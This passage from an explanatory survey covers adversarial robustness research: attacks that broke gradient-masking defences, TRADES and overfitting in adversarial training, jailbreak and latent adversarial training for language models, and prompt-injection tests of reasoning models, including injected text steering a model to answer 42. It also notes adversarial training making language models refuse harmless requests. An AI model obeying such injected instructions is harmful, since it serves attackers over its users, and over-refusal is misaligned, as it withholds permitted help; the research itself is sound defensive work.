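The results were much better on handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each compared every pixel with a threshold, which removed small changes to dark pixels, much as feature squeezing does when it reduces the colour depth. But when they built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test digit.

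Robust classification also requires a larger network. Very small digit classifiers could learn the ordinary task, but when trained against PGD they assigned every picture the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean pictures and from 43.7% to 45.8% under attack.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

Many other defences at the time reported better figures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, which were all claimed to be robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

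One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero or undefined and PGD can't use it. The attackers got around this by computing the network's output with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, compared with the 50% the inventors had reported.

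Other defences changed the input at random before classifying it, which made any single gradient unreliable, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group ran such long chains of computation that gradients shrank to nothing or grew without limit, and the attackers rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the chain. The seven also included the LID detector of Ma and colleagues, for which accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

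The two defences that did not hide their gradients were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what they had reported. The other defence was much weaker, keeping 15% accuracy even at half the perturbation budget.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
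- An attack built on a substitute model does better than a direct one.
- An attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss.

The PGD-trained networks showed none of these. That is good evidence but not proof, which would require showing that no method of attack works.

### TRADES and the cost in clean accuracy

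PGD training reduced accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, studied this cost by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The clean error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. For the PGD-trained network above, the robust error of 54.2% consists of a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%.

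Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. With f(x) for the model's prediction and x′ for an altered version of x within the budget, it minimizes the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalizes any change in the prediction when an attacker alters the input, which pushes decision boundaries away from the data. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts.

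Suppose network A has a clean loss of 0.3 and a second term of 0.2, and network B has 0.5 and 0.1. With a weight of 1 on the second term, the totals are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so training favors A, which is more accurate on clean inputs. With a weight of 6, the totals are 1.5 and 1.1, so training favors B, whose predictions are more stable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured the effect on a fairly small CIFAR-10 network.

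| Weight 1/λ | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On a larger network with a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0% under the same attack. A version of TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

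Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which some trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Inputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can move any of them into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is more robust but less useful, because it is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

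The example works because the budget is large enough to move an input across a true boundary between categories. How often this happens with photographs has to be measured, and the loss of clean accuracy varies a lot between tasks. On handwritten digits, raising the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 5 improved accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

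### Catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so a one-step attack would make training much faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that one-step training can work if each attack starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original picture. The FGSM-trained network with 0% accuracy under PGD had seemed to rule this out. With some general techniques for speeding up training, their one-step method took 12 minutes on CIFAR-10 and gave 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training with the same techniques took 69 minutes and gave 50.7%.

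Wong and colleagues also noticed that one-step training can fail abruptly, which they called catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes more robust for a while, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within a single pass through the training data. This is easy to miss because the network does better than ever on the attack used in training. In one run reported in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

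Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to a loss of the local linearity that FGSM relies on. When the network is highly nonlinear around an image, one large step in the direction of the gradient produces an example that doesn't fool it, so the network trains on examples that are too easy.

They also concluded that the random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, about 7 steps out of 255 instead of 8, rather than because it is random. The linear approximation is better over shorter distances. FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness did just as well (45.4% against 45.6%, stopping each run at its best point). With budgets of 10 or more, training with the random start collapsed to 0% too. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at a picture and at a random point nearby differ in direction. It prevented the collapse even at large budgets. Researchers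 have since tried many other remedies, including attack steps whose size adapts during training, which *SORA* (2026) describes.

It was still unclear why a network that lost its robustness during training did not recover it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the parameters every 100 batches during one-step training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same period, a running average of the parameters kept an accuracy under attack of 44–46%. Along a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss hardly changes, minimizing it does almost nothing to restore robustness.

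When robustness on held-out pictures drops, Pan resets the parameters to their running average. The reset does not save plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts along with the parameters. Pan therefore combined it with terms that, like the second term of TRADES, keep the outputs for clean and attacked pictures close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it.

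*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the failure by comparing it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular answer. On this view, the collapsed network responds to the pattern that FGSM leaves in the picture and neglects the picture's content. This explanation may well be compatible with the previous one, since it describes what the network ends up doing, while the previous one explains why training does not correct it.

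### Robust overfitting

Training against many-step attacks can also fail, but more slowly. Ordinary networks usually keep improving, or at least get no worse, the longer they train. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can become less robust on test images as training continues. On CIFAR-10, test error under PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each update), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though error on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

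The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early and keep the version of the network that performed best. This was enough for PGD training to match several years of apparent progress. TRADES had reported an error of 43.4%, which looked like a large improvement on PGD training, but PGD training achieved 43.2% when stopped early. TRADES had also relied on stopping early, and its error rose to 50.6% when they let it run to the end.

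Penalties on large parameters and standard ways of varying the training pictures did no better than early stopping, and larger networks also overfitted. Only training on additional unlabelled pictures gave better results than early stopping alone, and only at some points during training. This suggests the network was short of data.

### More data and the current record

TRADES can easily use unlabelled pictures, because its second term compares two predictions and needs no label. When real pictures run out, a generative model can supply more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which creates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. With 50 million synthetic pictures, compared with 50,000 real ones in the CIFAR-10 training set, they raised the record for robust accuracy by 4.6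 points to 70.7%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks these records by testing each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. It lowers a model's score if anyone finds a better attack. The table lists some of its results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Year | Method | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
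| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra pictures and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2019. There is a trade-off between the two for a given network and dataset, but more data and larger networks have improved both. Combining networks also helps. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, scores 95.2% on clean pictures and 69.7% under attack.

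The 2024 record, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still the highest in April 2026. Another method, MeanSparse, had reached 75.3% under the standard attacks, but an attack adapted to it reduced this to 73.1%. Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best figure on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.7%.

#### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues set their record while studying whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. For a network with N parameters and a training set of D pictures, the predicted loss is

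A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and it depends on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. The formula showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their data. With the same amount of compute, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by training a network less than a third the size on more data.

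The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfectly realistic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

To find out where the last 10% comes from, they showed people the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. The participants classified about 64% of them correctly. If people got all the other test pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. In many of the remaining cases, the attack budget was large enough to change what the picture actually showed, as in the example with stripes. Some pictures no longer contained a recognizable object, and others clearly showed something else, so most people and the network gave the same "wrong" label.

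Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid for this reason. Leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Only three members of the research team took part, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, so the estimate of human accuracy is rough. Even so, the best networks are evidently closer to human performance than their benchmark scores indicate, although a large gap remains.

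*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier both to classify images generated by a diffusion model and to match the diffusion model's internal features. It reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Training language models on attacks

An image classifier should still label an altered photograph of a dog "dog", but a language model should usually refuse a jailbreak. Adversarial training of language models therefore mostly teaches them to refuse attacks. It can also make them refuse harmless requests, much as it can make image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images.

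The most direct approach is to run an attack such as GCG against the current model, then train the model to refuse the prompts that succeeded. This is slow because an attacker can't change a token by a small amount, so GCG has to try many possible token swaps at each step. With 500 steps and 512 candidate swaps per step, one attack takes about 256,000 evaluations of the model, compared with ten or so for a typical image attack during training. The prompts also cover only the kinds of attack that the developers thought to run.

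Attacking the embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts its tokens, takes less compute. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. The altered vectors usually match no real token, so no user could type them, but a model that withstands them may also withstand attacks in actual text.

Latent adversarial training extends this to activations deeper in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical version. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. Let f(x) be the activations at a chosen layer and g the rest of the network. The objective is

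min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

A reply's loss L is low when the model is likely to give that reply. The attacker looks for a change δ to the activations that makes the harmless reply unlikely and the harmful one likely, and training then reverses this. Suppose the losses are 0.2 for the harmless reply and 2.3 for the harmful one, a difference of −2.1. If the attack changes them to 1.6 and 0.4, the difference rises to 1.2, and the training update lowers it again.

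In this version, the attack takes 16 PGD steps and changes the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. Four updates follow each attack, so each cycle takes about 20 passes, or five times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. Training needs only 500 steps.

Supporters expect this to cover attacks that nobody has written yet. Different jailbreaks may push the activations into similar states, and training on those states directly would protect against all of them. But the limit on δ has no natural meaning for activations. In images, a limit of 8 steps out of 255 roughly matches what people fail to notice, but nobody knows which prompts move the activations by less than 6. A real jailbreak may move them further, or in a direction that the attack used in training did not try.

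Another limitation is that the attacker in training only steers towards the fixed harmful replies in the dataset. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) removes the need for target replies, and reports that training then covers a broader range of harmful behaviour without making the model less useful.

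## The case for better extrapolation

Most useful systems constantly receive inputs unlike any in their training data, too many to refuse them all or to train on every kind. A driver who knows what a stop sign is for will stop at one covered in stickers, even without having seen one like it before. Some researchers therefore want models that apply the intended concept to new cases.

Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI made this case in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022). He argued that training data will never be perfect, so an AI system has to extend what it learned. Sometimes this is trivial, as in recognising that a car painted a new colour is still a car. It can also be hard, as when relativity replaced Newton's physics. "Energy" no longer meant quite the same thing, but physicists found a clear successor to the old concept.

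### What counts as outside the training data

Extrapolation also has a geometric definition, based on the convex hull of the training data. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a prediction as interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull, so today's models are already extrapolating.

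The reason is that in many dimensions nearly all the volume of a shape is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner part with 95% of the radius holds only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the volume. If N training points are spread evenly through a ball with many dimensions d, a new point is likely to fall inside their hull only if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

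Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs, which do not fill a ball evenly. They also tested internal features of a network trained on ImageNet. When they used 10 randomly chosen features, 92% of CIFAR test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 21% with 20 features and to zero with 30. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, got the opposite result for the last hidden layer of typical networks, where most test inputs lay inside the hull. According to both papers, being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training data is a better one.

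The hull argument therefore only slightly weakens the case for refusal. A detector that refused everything outside the hull would refuse nearly all ordinary pictures, but the refusal methods described earlier don't use the hull. They use distances to training examples, ratios of densities, or disagreement between rules that fit the data. The hull also contains images that a detector should refuse, such as the average of a photograph of a dog and one of a truck, for which neither label is right.

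### What networks do far from their data

It matters more what a network predicts when nothing in its training resembles the input. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the logits change at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest logit and the others normally keeps growing.

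With two labels, a gap of g gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). A gap of 1 gives 73% confidence. If making the input ten times larger raises the gap to 10, the confidence becomes 99.995%, even though the input is now further from the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a very mild condition on the network, scaling up almost any input eventually produces a high-confidence prediction. A system that refuses when the network's confidence is low will therefore accept some inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help, because scaling the input further restores the same confidence.

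The theorem does not directly cover photographs, whose pixel values have a fixed maximum, and it depends on the type of network. Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, give every label about the same probability far from the data. Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks to do something similar. They used PGD to find noise images on which the network was very confident, then trained it to give those images low confidence. Confidence also fell on unrelated photographs, while the error on the original task stayed about the same. This training improves refusal, but it doesn't help the network find the right answer.

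Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied when a network extrapolates correctly. Their ReLU networks became almost perfectly linear just outside the range of the training data. Suppose a network has learned y = x² from examples between −2 and 2. The slope at x = 2 is 4, and if the network continues in a straight line at that slope, it predicts 36 at x = 10 instead of 100.

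They identified two ways to make networks extrapolate better. The first is to train on data that cover all directions, which lets a network learn a linear function everywhere (they proved this for very wide two-layer networks). Collections of photographs often don't meet this condition. If every camel in a collection stands in a desert, the data contain no camels on grass. The second is to build the nonlinear part of the task into the network. For example, finding the shortest path through a graph involves adding lengths and taking the smallest total. If the network's design already includes taking the smallest total, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. With suitable designs and training data, their networks predicted well on graphs with sizes and structures absent from training. But designers can only use this method if they already know the structure of the task,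 and nobody can write down such a structure for recognizing dogs.

### Predictive features that people do not use

A network can also make mistakes on inputs very close to its training data, because it relies on patterns that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst change the perturbation budget allows. It argues that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. Networks are trained only for accuracy, so they use these features too, and an attacker can then make the features indicate the wrong label.

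In their main experiment, they took an ordinary classifier and chose a wrong label for each of its training pictures. They then made a small adversarial change to each picture so that the classifier would give it that label. A picture of a dog, for instance, still looked like a dog, but the classifier called it a cat. They trained a new network only on these altered pictures, with the wrong labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

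To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet when the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each category always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible animal would then get almost every test picture wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the adversarial changes, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

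This would explain why attacks transfer, since separately trained networks tend to pick up the same patterns. It also means more training on the same kind of data won't fix the problem, because these patterns do predict the labels. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that designers must explicitly build in human priors, meaning assumptions about which features should count. For example, adversarial training builds in the assumption that a small change should not alter the label.

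The experiment shows that such features exist, but not that they account for every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights. The features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

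### Longer reasoning

Developers can state the intended rule to a language model in words and give the model time to apply it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can make them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects against attacks, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks.

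In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, for example by filling it with many fake problems that all had the answer 42. More fake problems made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Hidden instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings. But an attacker who could set the model's embedding vectors freely still succeeded nearly every time.

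Longer reasoning did not reliably help the model resist harmful requests. An automated attacker reworded the requests until they no longer looked clearly harmful, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous policies, because even people often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Longer reasoning did help against human attackers, who needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed.

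*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in open models. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored from about 35% to 75%, but Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever the limit.

Longer reasoning also creates a risk if the attacker can read it, since it may contain a secret or harmful material. If each token carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. For one model, the share of reasoning texts free of injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose.

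#### Attacked images

A model can reason usefully about an image only if its vision component represents the image well. On photographs altered to fool other models, longer reasoning reduced the attack success rate against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps most when a model is already somewhat robust (*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, 2025). They gave 200 such photographs to three related models and measured each model's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning.

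| Model | Adversarial training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

With so few photographs, the differences between the three gains could easily be chance. A direct PGD attack gave clearer results. McDonald and colleagues repeated an instruction to trust the text over the image, as a crude substitute for reasoning. Repeating it five times raised the average number of steps the attack needed to fool the most robust model from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the model without adversarial training. On this evidence, reasoning adds to adversarial training but cannot replace it.

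#### When the model decides

Refusing a harmful request may involve little deliberation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether four open models would refuse, using the activations at the first reasoning token, and it reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. No model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones with reasoning switched on than with it switched off. Three of the four became more compliant overall, and the fourth refused more.

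So far, longer reasoning seems to help models apply a clear rule, but seems to help much less when it is unclear what the rule covers.

### Keeping several hypotheses

Armstrong and Aligned AI have developed concept extrapolation for cases where the training data leave the rule unclear. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the word always match, so the system can't learn from the pictures which one matters. If it later gains the ability to edit the words, it might write "happy" on pictures of unhappy people.

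The method has four steps:

1. Learn from the labelled training data.
2. Look at new, unlabelled inputs for features that used to go together and now come apart.
3. Form several hypotheses that all fit the training data but disagree on the new inputs.
4. Act in a way that does reasonably well under all of them, or ask a person which one is right.

The unlabelled inputs matter because far too many hypotheses fit the training data alone. Suppose every training picture labelled "zero" shows two zeros, one above the other, and every picture labelled "one" shows two ones arranged the same way. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also predict the label. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one and a one above a zero, then whole digits vary separately, and the useful hypotheses are that the top digit determines the label or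 that the bottom digit does.

Rejectron, described earlier, uses such disagreements to decide which inputs to refuse, whereas concept extrapolation uses them to work out what to ask.

#### The CoinRun test

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on a simple video game. The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere.

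Their algorithm, ACE, explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and produced two hypotheses, which matched these two goals. A "prudent" version then pursued the average of the two. In another version, the system showed a person one picture typical of each goal, and the person picked the right one. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

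| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent did little better than moving right at random, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

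This is a real improvement, but on a small problem. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on the new levels, so some of the gain may come from practice. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. The agent also faced an unusually easy choice between two goals that a person can tell apart at a glance, and no attacker was trying to confuse it.

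### Can the data select the intended rule?

The main objection to relying on extrapolation is that several rules can fit the training data, and the data cannot determine which one is intended. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, retells an apocryphal story about a system trained to spot tanks hidden in forests. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on overcast days, so "tank" and "sunny" fitted the data equally well. More data of the same kind would not have helped. Likewise, a million more CoinRun levels with the coin on the right would support "get the coin" and "go right" equally. Preferring the simplest rule can make things worse, since "go right" is arguably simpler.

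Armstrong and colleagues accept this point about training data, and their method uses information from elsewhere. Unlabelled inputs narrow down the hypotheses, and a person chooses among those that remain. This may take very little effort, since one yes-or-no answer settles a choice between two hypotheses and ten well-chosen answers can settle a choice among 1,024. If nobody is available to ask, the agent can act prudently, but only if some action does well under every hypothesis. If the agent should go left under one hypothesis and right under another, it has to pick one or stop.

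Armstrong also hopes that the intended concept will usually be among the simpler candidates. Suppose a system learns about happiness from videos of happy people. The rule "produce videos like these" fits the data perfectly, but a system that understands the world reasonably well should be able to find "make actual people happy" almost as easily. Armstrong called this a strong belief that he had not proved, and said no theory guarantees that concept extrapolation will succeed or fail.

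Adversarial examples are a harder test of concept extrapolation than CoinRun. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are rival hypotheses about what makes a picture a cat, and adversarial pictures are the inputs on which those hypotheses give different answers from people. Training the network on such a picture with its original label teaches it which hypothesis people intend. On this view, adversarial training already does part of what concept extrapolation proposes, but it has to do so for a vast number of patterns that nobody can name. An attacker can also look for inputs on which all the remaining hypotheses give the same wrong answer, so that the system has no reason to ask people which one they intend.

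## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

The case for refusal depends on the idea that it is easier to notice a strange input than to classify it correctly, just as a bank clerk can spot an altered cheque without knowing the original amount. Detectors do have an advantage over robust classifiers, as many researchers expected, but it is limited. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change up to some size can be used to build a classifier that withstands every change up to half that size.

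### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's detectors are classifiers that can also refuse an input. For a perturbation budget ε, a detector is robust on an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within distance ε of x, either gives the same label or refuses. A detector that refuses everything is not robust, because it refuses x itself.

Suppose a detector is robust on 75% of ordinary inputs. Tramèr's construction produces a classifier that never refuses and is robust on at least the same 75%, but only up to a distance of ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, in three steps.

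1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector refuses, search for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an input x on which the detector is robust, and let the attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, it must give the label y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it refuses, the search in step 2 can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input x′, but by the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route)

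d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and since the detector accepts it, its label must be y.

A one-dimensional example shows why the budget halves. Suppose a picture of a dog lies at 0 and ε is 2. The detector answers "dog" between −0.3 and 0.3, answers "cat" above 2.5, and refuses everywhere else. When it refuses, the classifier searches within ε/2, which is 1, for an input the detector accepts and uses that input's label. If the attacker moves the picture to 0.9, the search covers −0.1 to 1.9. The only accepted inputs there are labeled "dog", so the classifier is right. If the attacker moves it to 1.6, the search covers 0.6 to 2.6 and finds only inputs labeled "cat", so the classifier is wrong even though the detector correctly refused.

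Error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise, have the same property. A simple code sends every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid message. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. If the message was 000, this works after one flip (010 becomes 000) but not after two (011 becomes 111), so the code detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In Tramèr's analogy, ordinary inputs are the valid messages, the attacker's changes are the noise, and step 2 is the correction.

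### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also has a converse, which turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂, then searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it refuses. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

Suppose the classifier is robust around x, so that everything within ε/2 of x has the label y. The detector then accepts x. Now suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result, x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. It has the label y because the classifier is robust around x, and it has the same label as x̂ because the detector's search around x̂ found no other label. So x̂ has the label y.

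Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which doesn't always exist under some measures. For example, if distance is the number of pixels that differ, and two pictures differ in exactly three, no picture is within one and a half pixels of both.

The new detector also rejects some ordinary inputs that the classifier labels correctly, because they lie within ε/2 of an input it labels differently. If a classifier is 90% accurate on ordinary inputs and 70% accurate under attack, the detector gives the right answer on only 70% of ordinary inputs. Building a classifier from a detector doesn't reduce accuracy in this way, since the classifier is at least as accurate on ordinary inputs as the original detector.

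### What the slow search means

Neither construction is practical, because both have to search a huge space. Even if values can change only in whole brightness steps, a limit of 4 steps up or down leaves nine options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, or about 10^2,931 pictures. Gradient methods can search for an accepted input much faster, but they may miss it.

But the constructions need no extra training data, so any proof that robust classification requires a certain amount of data also applies to detection at twice the distance. So does a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that high accuracy on ordinary inputs rules out high robust accuracy in some tasks. (Tramèr's paper says half the distance here, but the theorem implies twice.) Proofs that robust classification takes too much computing time do not carry over to detection, because a fast detector would only imply a slow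 classifier.

Tramèr argues that a very robust but very slow classifier would be nearly as surprising as a fast one, because nobody knows how to turn unlimited computing time into robustness. Lack of data seems to be the main obstacle. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that in one artificial task, robustness requires more data however much computing power is available. The later record by Bartoldson and colleagues fits this view fairly well, since they used much of their computing power to train on 300 million synthetic pictures. But Tramèr presents the data argument as evidence, not proof, and Schmidt's theorem doesn't rule out a slow search that could achieve what current classifiers can't.

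### What published detectors implied

The theorem helps check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Suppose one team announces a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and another announces a detector with 90% at 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so other researchers would probably doubt the first claim. The second claim implies the first if we ignore computing time, so it is at least as doubtful, even though it sounds more modest because the model is allowed to refuse inputs.

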